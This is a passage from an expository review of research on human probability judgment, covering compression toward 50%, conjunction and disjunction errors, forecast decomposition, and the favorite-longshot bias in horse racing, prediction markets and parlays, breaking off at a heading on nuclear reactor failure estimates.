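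Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show how random error can compress even the average answer. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each time they check an episode, there is a small probability d that they misread it, either missing the event or seeing it where it wasn't. If the event happened in a share p of the episodes, they correctly count a fraction 1−d of that share and wrongly count a fraction d of the rest:

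mean estimate = p(1−d) + (1−p)d = (1−2d)p + d

With d at 5%, a true 1% becomes 5.9% on average, a true 99% becomes 94.1%, and 50% doesn't change. Misreading is equally likely in both directions, but when an event is rare, there are far more chances to see it when it didn't happen than to miss it when it did. The formula is the same as Zihlmann's mixture for a yes-or-no question, with 2d as the weight on the default, but in this model nobody is drawn to a default.

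The model also explains why people's probabilities for separate possibilities often add up to more than 100%. Misreadings affect the estimate for each possibility separately. If exactly one of n possibilities must happen, the average estimates add up to 1 + (n−2)d. For two possibilities the total is exactly 100%, which matches what experiments find. For the eight basketball teams in Fox and Tversky's study, a total above 200% would require the fans to misread more than one memory in six (d above about 17%). That error rate is high for a model built on small errors, and the fans probably had other reasons for their estimates, such as thinking about each team's strengths in isolation.

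Misreading alone can't explain the death estimates. If d were one in a million, misreading would add about 205 deaths to the estimate for every rare cause, which is about the right size for botulism. But the estimate for heart disease would stay close to 738,000, and a larger d would raise it, so something else must have lowered the estimates for common causes.

### A sensible pull toward the middle

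Compression can also be a reasonable response to having little information. Someone who can recall 18 launches of a rocket, all successful, shouldn't conclude that it can never fail. If their starting assumption, or prior, was that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, probability theory implies that they should add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 19/20, or 95%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020 that people judge probabilities in roughly this way, by recalling or imagining a few cases and then adjusting for how few there are.

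With 18 cases and this prior, the mean estimate is 0.9p + 0.05, the same as Costello and Watts's formula gives when d is 5%. Average answers therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but repeated answers from the same person can. If an event never happens, no sample of 18 cases contains it, so a person who uses the prior answers 5% every time. A person who misreads memories also averages 5%, but their answers vary because the number of misreadings varies.

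In *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, Tee, Sundh, Chater and colleagues report that an earlier comparison of averages and variability favored a prior. They then tested whether the prior adapts, using two new experiments in which the probabilities participants judged were not spread symmetrically around 50%. The prior that best fitted the answers was still close to symmetric.

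Whether this pull is an error depends on how success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then 95% is the right estimate after 18 successes, and raising it to 99% would make it worse. But the success rates of parts in a well-made machine aren't spread evenly. If ten parts each have a 99% chance of working, the average estimate for each is 94.1%, and multiplying ten of those gives about 54% instead of 90%. People whose prior doesn't adapt will underestimate the probability of chains of near-certain steps, even if the same prior serves them well elsewhere.

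Estimates of population shares follow a similar curve. In YouGov polls, Americans estimated on average that 21% of adults were transgender, when the actual share was about 0.6%. They estimated that 30% were gay or lesbian, when the share was 3%, and that 29% were bisexual, when it was 4%. Assuming a crossover at 50%, these errors correspond to g between 0.24 and 0.28, which is very strong compression.

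Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception*, argue that people make the same kind of error about proportions of all sorts, though many commentators have read such errors as evidence of prejudice or misinformation. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary of their work for the Psychonomic Society, Weisberg writes that their data show no sign of bias about particular groups beyond what the general model predicts. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, make the same case about the groups that feature most in American politics. They argue that people unsure of a proportion shift their estimate toward what they expect proportions in general to be. In an experiment with 3,906 Americans in spring 2025, YouGov asked about gun owners, pet owners and car owners as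 well as transgender people and graduates, and again found that people greatly overestimate small groups.

The crossover is near 50% for probabilities but near four in a million for deaths, which is hard to explain unless the form of the question helps determine it. People estimating a number of deaths lack the midpoint that a scale from 0 to 100% provides, and are more likely to start from the reference figure or from a typical item on the list. A value of g or a crossover measured on one kind of question may therefore be badly wrong for another.

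### "Fifty-fifty"

In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argue that many people write "50" to mean that they have no idea, as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", rather than to give an estimate. Such answers are more common when people write a number in a blank space than when they mark a point on a scale. Enke and Graeber interpret President Obama's "50:50" about bin Laden the same way.

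A minority of these answers can make a whole population's estimates look compressed. If four people in ten answer 50% to the question about transgender adults and the other six answer about 1.7%, the average is 21%, the same as in the YouGov polls, even though no one has moved an estimate partway toward the middle. The full set of answers would show whether this had happened, because "don't know" answers pile up at exactly 50%, while noise or a prior shifts everyone's answer a little. These answers can't explain the death estimates, because the participants gave numbers of deaths and so couldn't answer 50%.

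One answer of 50% can badly distort a chained estimate. If all ten steps should be rated 95% but one is rated 50%, the estimated chance of success falls from 60% to 32%. Compressing all ten steps with a g of 0.7 lowers it only slightly more.

### Reluctance to go to the end of the scale

Extremity aversion differs from the other explanations because it is a motive. The best experiments on it are about quantities, not probabilities. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons asked people to predict the total points in professional basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. Participants could move away from the expert's number only up to a limit, which they calculated by adding 6 to the last digit of their phone number, so they all knew the limit was arbitrary.

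Participants were less likely to move a prediction by at least 6 points when 6 was the most they could move it. With a 6-point limit, 44% of predictions moved the full 6, compared with 57% that moved 6 or more with a 15-point limit. The rewards should have had the opposite effect. Participants earned a bonus for getting as close to the true score as their limit allowed, so someone limited to 6 points would earn it by choosing 6 whenever the true score was more than 6 points away. The result was similar in another experiment, where all participants saw the same range of numbers and only the available buttons differed. This rules out the explanation that the wider range had drawn their answers outward.

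These experiments show that extremity aversion exists, but the effect was modest. In the comparison above, people with the 6-point limit moved 3.90 points on average, and people with the 15-point limit moved 4.36, counting any move above 6 as 6. A probability scale also has fixed ends, and 99% may feel extreme for reasons that don't apply to a basketball score, such as the embarrassment of being wrong.

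For the death estimates, Lichtenstein and colleagues considered the idea that people avoid very large and very small numbers, and rejected it. They had other students compare how often different words appear in print, with true ratios of up to about 6,000 to 1, and the students tended to overestimate the large ratios. With occupations, students underestimated only ratios of around 1,000 to 1. A general dislike of big numbers should have affected all three tasks. Hertwig and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that a tendency not to use very high numbers might explain some of what random error doesn't explain in their data.

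### Whether people would accept a corrected number

The explanations imply different reactions when someone sees a more extreme version of their own answer. A person who wrote "50" to mean "I don't know" has no estimate to defend and should accept any number that comes with a reason. A person with extremity aversion may privately agree with the more extreme number but still not want to write it down. They should be willing to bet at more extreme odds than they state.

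Someone who misreads memories has no better number in mind, so a small correction should seem reasonable to them if they would give a different answer tomorrow anyway. Someone who relies on a prior has already given their best judgment of limited evidence. They should reject a mechanical correction because it adds no evidence, but a table of death statistics ought to persuade them.

The participants who gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1 fit none of these descriptions. They stated extreme numbers, and most of those who were offered a bet on their high odds accepted. They would probably have resisted a correction, which would have had to make their odds less extreme.

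Lichtenstein and colleagues came closest to testing how people respond to correction. They showed students 19 pairs of causes that an earlier group had badly misjudged, along with that group's average answers, and asked for better ones. They also told some of the students how news coverage and memorable deaths distort such judgments. On average, 54% of the students who got this explanation moved an answer closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The students knew the earlier answers were badly wrong, and some knew why, but they still couldn't reliably tell which way to change them.

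## Judging compound events in the laboratory

People can estimate the chance that several events all happen by estimating the probability of each and multiplying, or by judging the whole event directly. When each one is likely, reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the multiplied estimate too low. In most laboratory studies where people judged the whole event, their estimates were too high.

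### Seven draws from a bag

Maya Bar-Hillel reported the classic experiment in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Her participants, who were school students, chose which of two events to bet on. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe three kinds of event, all involving bags of red and white marbles:

- **Simple:** drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, a 50% chance.
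- **Conjunctive:** drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, replacing the marble each time. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- **Disjunctive:** drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, again with replacement. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

A significant majority preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and participants also preferred the simple bet to the disjunctive one, so most backed the less likely event both times. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, had already studied outcomes that depend on a correct choice at each of several stages, such as the choice of transport on each leg of a journey. Later writers cite their work and Bar-Hillel's as evidence that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions.

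The participants must have made these choices because they combined the draws incorrectly, not because they had a distorted view of the final probabilities. A compression formula or a decision-weight curve moves 48%, 50% and 52% up or down but leaves them in the same order.

Compressing the component probabilities before combining them makes the puzzle worse. With g = 0.7, a 90% chance of red becomes 82.3%, and the chance of seven reds in a row comes to 26%. In the disjunctive bet, a 10% chance of red becomes 17.7%, and the chance of at least one red in seven draws comes to 74%. Anyone who compressed the single-draw probabilities and then combined them correctly would avoid the conjunctive bet and prefer the disjunctive one, but Bar-Hillel's participants did the opposite.

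### Starting from the component

Tversky and Kahneman attribute these errors to anchoring. A person judging the chance of succeeding on all seven draws, at 90% each, starts from 90% and doesn't go down far enough. When judging the chance of at least one success in seven draws at 10% each, the same person starts from 10% and doesn't go up far enough. In another of their examples, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

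Bar-Hillel's bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who starts at 90% and adjusts 94% of the way to the right answer still ends up at 50.4% and so prefers the conjunctive bet.

Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, measured how much people underestimate disjunctions. They asked American adults to imagine a jar with one red marble among 20, and 20 draws with replacement. The chance of drawing at least one red is 64%, but the average estimate was 42%. With 100 marbles and 100 draws, or 300 and 300, the chance is about 63%, and the average estimate was 38% in both cases. In all three cases, the average estimate was about 60% of the way from the chance on a single draw to the right answer.

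A pull toward 50% could not have lowered a correct 64% to 42%. Compressing the single-draw probabilities with g = 0.7 and then combining them would have given 91% for the small jar and more than 99% for the largest.

The averages call for some caution, because Yousif and Keil told participants that the answer was neither 100% nor the chance on a single draw, after many people in a pilot had given one of those two answers. Answering 5% for the small jar is anchoring with no adjustment, while adding 5% twenty times gives 100%.

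Yousif and Keil also found a version of the problem in which the error disappears or reverses. Participants imagined pressing a button 100 times, with a 1% chance of a prize each time, instead of drawing marbles from a jar. The arithmetic is the same, but average estimates were 19 to 31 points higher than for the marbles, and close to the truth. Of 100 people choosing between bets, 71 preferred the hundred presses, with a 63% chance of a prize, to a single press with a 65% chance. Others had to divide 100% among no prize, one prize, and two or more. Their answers implied a 75% chance of at least one prize from the button, compared with 38% for people who answered the same question about marbles.

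Anchoring on the component would not produce such a difference. Yousif and Keil suggest that people think the button draws on a limited stock of outcomes, so a prize must eventually come, whereas putting each marble back makes it obvious that every draw starts afresh. They allow for other explanations, such as a greater sense of control over drawing marbles. The rule that people underestimate disjunctions is therefore too general. It isn't obvious whether an engineer thinking about a hundred valves would reason like someone drawing marbles or someone pressing a button.

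Tversky and Kahneman used the rule to predict that people would be too optimistic about plans that need many steps and would underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, fails. Compressed component probabilities have the opposite effect, making people too pessimistic about the plan and too alarmed about the reactor. Both predictions can be right, because anchoring on the component affects people who judge the whole, while compression affects people who calculate from the parts.

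Anchoring may cause some of the compression. Tversky and Kahneman had one group name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that they judged the odds to be 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a given side. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds themselves, giving a median answer of 3 to 1. Events that the first group had put at 10% happened 24% of the time, so its estimates were far too extreme. The second group was too cautious, since events it put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who name a value start from their best guess, while people who state odds may start from even chances.

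### The conjunction fallacy

People sometimes rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its components, although it cannot be. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a liberal philosophy student. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reports that 85% of 142 participants thought she was more likely to become a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

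The conjunction fallacy is largest when one component is likely and the other unlikely. Busemeyer and colleagues plot average estimates from 60 experimental conditions. The estimate for the conjunction exceeded the estimate for the less likely component by more than 10 points in only 12 of them, and all 12 paired an event rated below 40% with one rated above 70%. The errors were also larger when participants judged the conjunction before its components.

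Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, propose that people take a weighted average of the components instead of multiplying them. For a conjunction, the lower probability gets more weight:

judged chance of both = β × lower component + (1−β) × higher component

Later work puts β at about 0.8. The table applies that value to average estimates that Busemeyer and colleagues take from a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen.

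| Judged components | Judged chance of both | Product | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% and 19% | 18% | 5% | 21% |
| 77% and 23% | 38% | 18% | 34% |
| 76% and 69% | 67% | 52% | 70% |

The product is the right answer only if the events are independent, and some of the pairs may not have been. Still, the weighted average is within four points of people's answers in every row, while the product is 13 to 20 points below them. Only the middle row shows an outright conjunction fallacy, but people probably overestimated the other two conjunctions as well.

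Random error is the main rival explanation. In Costello and Watts's model of misread memories, a person who judges a conjunction and a component separately will sometimes give the conjunction the higher number by chance. But if the error rate is the same for both, the average estimate for the conjunction can't be higher than the average for the component. In the middle row, the conjunction averages 38% and the component 23%. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, also checked whether people whose answers varied more from one occasion to the next committed the fallacy more often, and found a correlation close to zero.

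Costello and Watts have a different kind of evidence. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and people's estimates come close to satisfying this on average, even though the separate estimates are biased. That is impressive, but averaging can produce it too. If people give 80% of the weight to the lower component for "and", and 80% to the higher component for "or", the two compound estimates always add up to the same total as the two components. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater note in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that the sum is zero across events as a whole but departs from zero in predictable ways for particular pairs. In one set of answers about Linda, people gave 83% for feminist, 26% for bank teller, 36% for both and 60% for either, which leaves 13 points over.

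### Compressed parts and an inflated whole

The 2013 experiments by Nilsson and colleagues are especially useful because the same people judged both single events and their conjunctions, and the right answers were known. In the first experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a solid-colored marble from each box and the chance of particular results from two boxes at once.

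The students' component estimates were compressed toward 50%. They averaged 83% and 82% for the two boxes with 95% solid marbles, 71% for a box with 80%, and 32% for a box with 20%. These errors correspond to g between about 0.5 and 0.65. Yet the students overestimated the conjunctions by 18 percentage points on average. More experience with the boxes improved their ranking of the conjunctions but hardly changed the overestimation, which was still 17 points in the second half of the experiment.

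In the second experiment, 20 of 41 students could see their own component estimates on the screen while they judged the conjunctions. They overestimated by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 points for the students who relied on memory. But results varied widely among these 20 students. By the last round, 8 of them committed the conjunction fallacy on fewer than 10% of questions, while 6 committed it on more than 90%. Those six gave very consistent answers from round to round, so they seem to have been following a rule rather than guessing. Writing the components down helps some people combine them properly, but others just average the numbers.

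### When averaging is good enough

Juslin, Nilsson and Winman argued in 2009 that averaging can serve people well when they know the components only roughly. As Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) summarize the claim, adding up weighted components is often as accurate as following probability theory if the input is noisy, for example because it comes from a small sample. Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, report a stronger result from earlier work: when the components are uncertain, their weighted average can correlate better with the true joint probability than their product does.

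Estimates can correlate highly with the true probabilities and still all be too high. Suppose two independent events each have a probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. With β at 0.8, the weighted average exceeds the product by a mean of 15 points, with a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Someone who averages would therefore rank pairs of events almost perfectly but overestimate nearly all of them by a similar amount. The students in Basel overestimated by roughly as much.

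Sundh and Denrell show that the best possible estimate, plotted as a surface above the two components, is close to two flat planes. A weighted average has that shape, which helps explain its accuracy. They conclude that a tradeoff between bias and sensitivity to random error in the components doesn't fully explain it. In this example, small random errors affect the weighted average about as much as they affect the product, so the average has little advantage in sensitivity to make up for its bias.

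The rule succeeds with two components but not with long chains. An average never falls below its lowest component, however many there are. Ten steps at 95% average 95%, and so do a hundred. The table compares two people who compress their components with g = 0.7. One then combines them correctly, and the other averages them.

| Event | True chance | Compressed, then combined correctly | Compressed, then averaged |
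|---|---|---|---|
| Two 95% steps both succeed | 90% | 79% | 89% |
| Seven 90% draws all succeed | 48% | 26% | 82% |
| Ten 95% steps all succeed | 60% | 30% | 89% |
| Three 10% steps all succeed | 0.1% | 0.55% | 18% |
| At least one success in seven 10% draws | 52% | 74% | 18% |
| At least one of ten 1% failures | 9.6% | 32% | 3.9% |

With only two likely steps, averaging gives nearly the right answer because the errors from compression and averaging almost cancel. With seven or ten likely steps, one method gives an estimate that is too high and the other gives one that is too low, as in both disjunctive examples. With three unlikely steps, however, compression and averaging both push the estimate up, and averaging makes it 177 times too high.

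Forecasters often check a calculated figure against their impression of the whole. If the figure for a long chain of likely steps is much lower than the impression, compression may have lowered the figure, averaging may have raised the impression, or both. They can't tell from the gap alone which number to change.

The evidence is less clear on whether people ignore the number of components. Irvine had lay participants read detailed legal cases in which the plaintiff had to prove every element of a claim. They responded to the strength of the evidence but gave equivalent answers to cases with two elements and cases with four, and very few naturally multiplied the probabilities. If each element independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 49% for two elements and 24% for four. However, in *The Conjunction Effect*, participants judged conjunctions of three statements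 less likely than conjunctions of two, as they should, even though many committed the conjunction fallacy. A pure averaging rule wouldn't produce that difference unless the added statements were less likely than the others. Perhaps people make some allowance for the number of parts when each is a short statement, but lose track of it when each comes with a page of evidence.

### Whether splitting a question helps

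If people combine probabilities badly, it may help to ask them only for the components and then calculate the combined probability. Any improvement depends partly on how the analyst splits the question.

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out mathematically how random errors in the components carry over into the combined estimate, and compared the resulting error with that of a direct answer. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher then ran two experiments, reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. The answers reached through a related event were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

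Their method uses the rule

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

For example, a football team might have an 80% chance of winning if its best striker is fit and a 40% chance otherwise. If the striker has a 60% chance of being fit, the team's chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. This is a weighted average of two estimates for the same event, so random errors partly cancel. If each of the three inputs has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the result has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Multiplying two steps of 80% also gives 64%, but the same errors in those steps produce a standard deviation of about 11 points.

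The difference also matters for compression. With g = 0.7, the three inputs about the football team combine to 60%, the same result as compressing the 64% directly, while compressing the two 80% steps and multiplying them gives 53%. Good results from conditioning on a related event are therefore weak evidence for multiplying a chain of steps. Kleinmuntz and his coauthors also attribute part of the benefit to less extreme answers. Less extreme answers help people who are overconfident, as people answering general knowledge questions often are, but would not help someone whose answers are already too close to the middle.

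Few studies have directly tested multiplied forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group's direct ones. Most of the successes they describe involved splitting a time series into parts, such as trend and seasonal variation, which has little in common with multiplying the chances of successive events. The review repeats a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that the forecaster gets tired. The post suggests that four people could run an experiment on multiplied forecasts in under six hours by making 70 forecasts and choosing the method for each at random. With about 35 forecasts per method, the experiment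 could detect only a large difference.

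## Horse-racing bets on the first two or three finishers

Racetracks sell bets on single horses and on combinations of horses. The odds show how people betting their own money price a chain of events, and whether that price is consistent with the prices of the individual events.

### Favorites and longshots

American tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which the track takes a cut of the money bet and divides the rest among the winning bets. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives an example with $1,000 in bets and a 10% cut, which leaves $900. If $450 was bet on the winner, each $1 bet on that horse pays back $2. The odds therefore depend only on how bettors spread their money. Odds of 4/1 mean a profit of $4 on a $1 bet, so a bettor breaks even at those odds if the horse wins one race in five.

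If bettors judged the horses correctly and cared only about their average winnings, every bet would lose the same percentage on average. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tested this on 6.4 million starts, covering every US race from 1992 to 2001. Betting at random lost 23% of the money. Backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, while backing horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. This pattern is called the favorite-longshot bias, and researchers have found it at most of the tracks they have studied since 1949.

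If bettors lose an average of 61% of their stakes on horses at exactly 100/1, those horses win about one race in 260. Bettors would need them to win one in 101 to break even. The track's cut accounts for only part of that gap.

### Why win bets can't settle the cause

Bettors may know that the horse wins one race in 260 and back it anyway because they enjoy the risk. Or they may care only about average winnings and mistakenly believe that it wins one race in 101, if we ignore the track's cut.

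Win bets can't separate these explanations, a difficulty that Davidson and his coauthors recognized in laboratory gambles. At any odds O, the data give one true frequency of winning, p. If not betting has a utility of 1, a risk-lover finds the bet just acceptable when the utility of winning, U(O), is 1/p. Someone who misjudges the chances thinks the bet is fair when their perceived probability of winning, π(p), is 1/(O+1). Each explanation has one free curve to fit to one observed curve, so both fit perfectly.

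A bet on the first two horses in order, called an exacta, can separate them. A risk-lover who knows the true chances cares only about the overall chance and the payout, and so treats an exacta at 39/1 like a single horse at 39/1. In Snowberg and Wolfers's misperception model, bettors instead misjudge each stage separately and multiply:

perceived chance of the exacta = π(A wins) × π(B comes second, given that A wins)

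Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B at 9/1, so their perceived chances of winning are 20% and 10%. If A wins, the other horses share the remaining 80%, so B's perceived chance of finishing second is 10/80, or 1/8. This step, known as the Harville formula, treats the contest for second place as a new race among the remaining horses. The exacta with A first then has a perceived chance of 1/5 × 1/8, or 1/40, which means odds of 39/1. With B first, the chance is 1/10 × 2/9, or 1/45, and the odds are 44/1. Snowberg and Wolfers observed average odds of 39/1 and 44/1 for such pairs.

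The risk-love model gives wrong estimates for the same pair. Bets on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 both lose about 18%, but bets on single horses at 39/1 lose more. The model therefore implies that an exacta at 39/1 also loses more, and so it underestimates the exacta's chance. Because the data give the payout only for the winning combination, the model's error depends on which horse won. When the fitted curve described below is used in place of the utility function, the model gives A a 47% chance of having beaten B in races where A won, and about 60% in races where B won. Across 60,288 races, the risk-love model's predictions of which horse came first were negatively correlated with the results, while the misperception model's were positively correlated.

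### How well the misperception model did

Snowberg and Wolfers also compared both models with the actual prices of exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order).

| Bet | Number of bets | How often the misperception model was closer | Its average error | Average error of the risk-love model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 57.9% | 28.0% | 34.3% |
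| Quinella | 70,169 | 54.0% | 36.3% | 39.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 71.1% | 57.4% | 100% |

The Harville formula may be wrong, for example because a beaten favorite is often injured. The misperception model was still closer for all three types of bet when the observed frequencies of second-place finishes were used instead of the formula, though it was closer for only 51.3% of quinellas.

The misperception model does better than the risk-love model, but its trifecta prices are still off by more than half on average, and neither model explains exactas well at long odds. Snowberg and Wolfers also note that bettors who misjudge the chance of the whole combination, rather than the chance at each stage, would produce the same prices as risk-lovers, so the test rejects that kind of misperception too.

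With the Harville formula, the misperception model's exacta odds depend only on the win odds. Bettors who treated the win odds as accurate and multiplied the implied probabilities would arrive at the same prices, whatever had distorted the win odds. The results are therefore better evidence about how bettors price combinations than about why they overbet longshots.

These betting results also differ from the laboratory results on conjunctions. A bettor who averaged the probabilities of the two stages, with 80% of the weight on the less likely one, would give the exacta with A first a 14% chance, or odds of about 6/1. The real odds were far longer, perhaps because bettors can see the win odds and some of them use them to calculate the chances.

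### Three stages at 1% each

Snowberg and Wolfers found that Prelec's weighting function fits the win bets closely if its exponent α is 0.928. With this curve, bettors treat a 1% chance as about 1.6%. Multiplying the estimates for three such stages gives 4.2 in a million, when the true chance is one in a million. Applying the curve directly to the one-in-a-million chance gives about 11 in a million, so pricing the stages separately reduces the error.

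The distortion is much milder at the racetrack than in the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, so multiplying three such weights gives 166 times the true chance. The racetrack curve also lowers the estimate for a chain of likely steps only slightly. It turns 95% into 93.8%, so ten such steps come to 53% instead of 60%.

### Other explanations of the bias

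Some explanations apply only where bookmakers set the odds. A bookmaker who suspects that some customers have inside information has a reason to shorten the odds on longshots, because an informed bet costs the bookmaker far more at 50/1 than at 2/1. Bookmakers who dislike rare, large payouts may also build a bigger margin into longshots. However, Snowberg and Wolfers found the bias about as strong at American tracks, where betting is pari-mutuel and no bookmaker sets the odds, as among British bookmakers.

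Disagreement among bettors can produce the bias even if their beliefs are right on average. Whelan explains an argument that Mukhtar Ali made in 1977. Suppose the favorite has a 90% chance of winning, bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 80% to 100%, everyone stakes the same amount, and the operator takes no cut. If the odds were fair, half the bettors would prefer the favorite and half the longshot. The money would then be split equally, and a pari-mutuel pool would give both the same odds, so the odds can't stay fair. They settle where 83% of the money is on the favorite and 17% on the longshot. Backers of the longshot lose 40% on average, and backers of the favorite gain 8%.

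In Whelan's version of the model, bettors' estimates are spread evenly within σ of the true chance p, and the share of the money bet on a team is (p + σ)/(1 + 2σ). This is a weighted average of p and 50%, the same form as Zihlmann's formula for individual answers. A market price can therefore be compressed toward 50% even when the bettors' average belief is not.

In *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, Green, Lee and Rothschild (2018) argue that tracks deliberately mislead bettors, because the resulting mispricing attracts professionals whose bets the tracks also tax. Many tracks print "morning-line" odds before betting starts. These don't affect payouts, but uninformed bettors may rely on them. In data from 30 American tracks, horses with a morning line of 30/1 won about 1% of their races, when those odds suggest about 3%, and horses at 1/1 won nearly two in three. Late bettors, many of them professionals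 who receive rebates, partly correct the final odds.

Unlike the other explanations, theirs accounts for why the bias is severe at some tracks and absent at others. Hong Kong's race cards have no morning lines, and studies there found no bias. But there are too few tracks to rule out other differences between them as the cause, and deceptive race cards can't explain the same bias in markets without race cards.

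### Prediction markets near 0 and 100

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds to a 5% chance. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected over 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, while contracts above 50 cents made small gains. Small errors in probability can cause such losses, since a 5-cent contract that pays off 3% of the time loses 40% on average.

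In their model, disagreement and fees alone didn't reproduce these returns. The model fitted well only if traders' average belief lay about 6 to 12% of the way from the true chance to 50%. At 9%, traders would judge a 1% chance to be 5.4%, almost the same as its weight in the 1992 formula. However, Kalshi's prices were in whole cents with a minimum of 1 cent, so a contract with a 0.1% chance cost at least ten times what it was worth. The model doesn't include this limit, so some of the bias it attributes to traders' beliefs may come from the limit instead. The bias also looked weaker in the 2025 data.

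Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the size and direction of the bias depended on how they averaged the results. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, though the margin of error includes zero. These purchases lost 6.3% when every market counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related markets were grouped into equally weighted events. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83% of the money spent. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports.

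A pull toward the middle doesn't explain all of the mispricing. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found that Kalshi traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", which could reflect a preference for betting that something will happen. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that longshots in temperature markets were overpriced well ahead of the date. But in the last 1 to 12 hours, the main error was that traders paid too much for favorites, so adjusting those prices further toward 100% would have made them less accurate.

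Kalshi's sports markets had the opposite problem shortly before they closed. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million trades and found that prices were accurate from about four hours to half an hour before the close. In the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid off, so those prices were too close to the middle. This distortion has the same direction as the laboratory one when both curves are plotted on the same axes. Moshrefi describes the fitted curve as the reverse of the laboratory curve, but the fitted curve shows outcomes for a given price, while the laboratory curve shows the weight people give to a known chance.

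### Bets with many legs

A parlay pays only if all of its bets, or legs, win, so its price is a conjunctive estimate. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays on separate games with the product of their legs' prices, using only legs from the period when single prices were accurate. With two to four legs, the typical parlay cost almost exactly the product. With eight legs it cost 7% more, with ten 22% more and with eleven 31% more, though few trades had that many legs. Compressed leg prices can't explain the markup, since the leg prices were accurate. The markup must have arisen when traders priced the combination, either as a fee for risk or because buyers would pay extra for a large prize.

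Parlays priced at 30% won only about 24% of the time, which is hard to explain if the legs of the shorter parlays were priced accurately and their probabilities were multiplied correctly. The data cover 15 days, and many parlays probably shared the same games, so a few upsets could have caused the shortfall.

At ordinary sportsbooks, the bookmaker's margin compounds as well. In *Compounding an Edge?* (2026), Whelan reports that New Jersey bettors lost 19.2% of the money they staked on parlays in 2025, compared with 4.9% on other bets. The median parlay has five legs, and a 4.9% margin on each would compound to 22%, so bettors could lose this much without misjudging any probabilities.

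It is harder to explain why bettors buy parlays. Whelan calculates that bettors who believe they have found mispriced odds should combine at most two legs if each has no more than an even chance of winning, almost regardless of how much they dislike risk. A five-leg parlay makes sense for them only if each leg has at least about a 70% chance, and most legs have a chance closer to 50% or lower. Bettors may overestimate the chance that all five legs win, as people do in laboratory studies of conjunctions, or they may just like the large prize.

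## Adding up small failure chances in nuclear reactors

An estimate of the chance that a reactor's core melts is disjunctive. A core can melt in many ways, each very unlikely, and analysts add up their chances. If compression raises each small chance, the total should be too high, as it was for the machine with ten parts. But analysts can also make the total too low by overlooking ways for a reactor to fail, or by treating failures as independent when one cause can produce several.

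### From a broken pipe to a melted core

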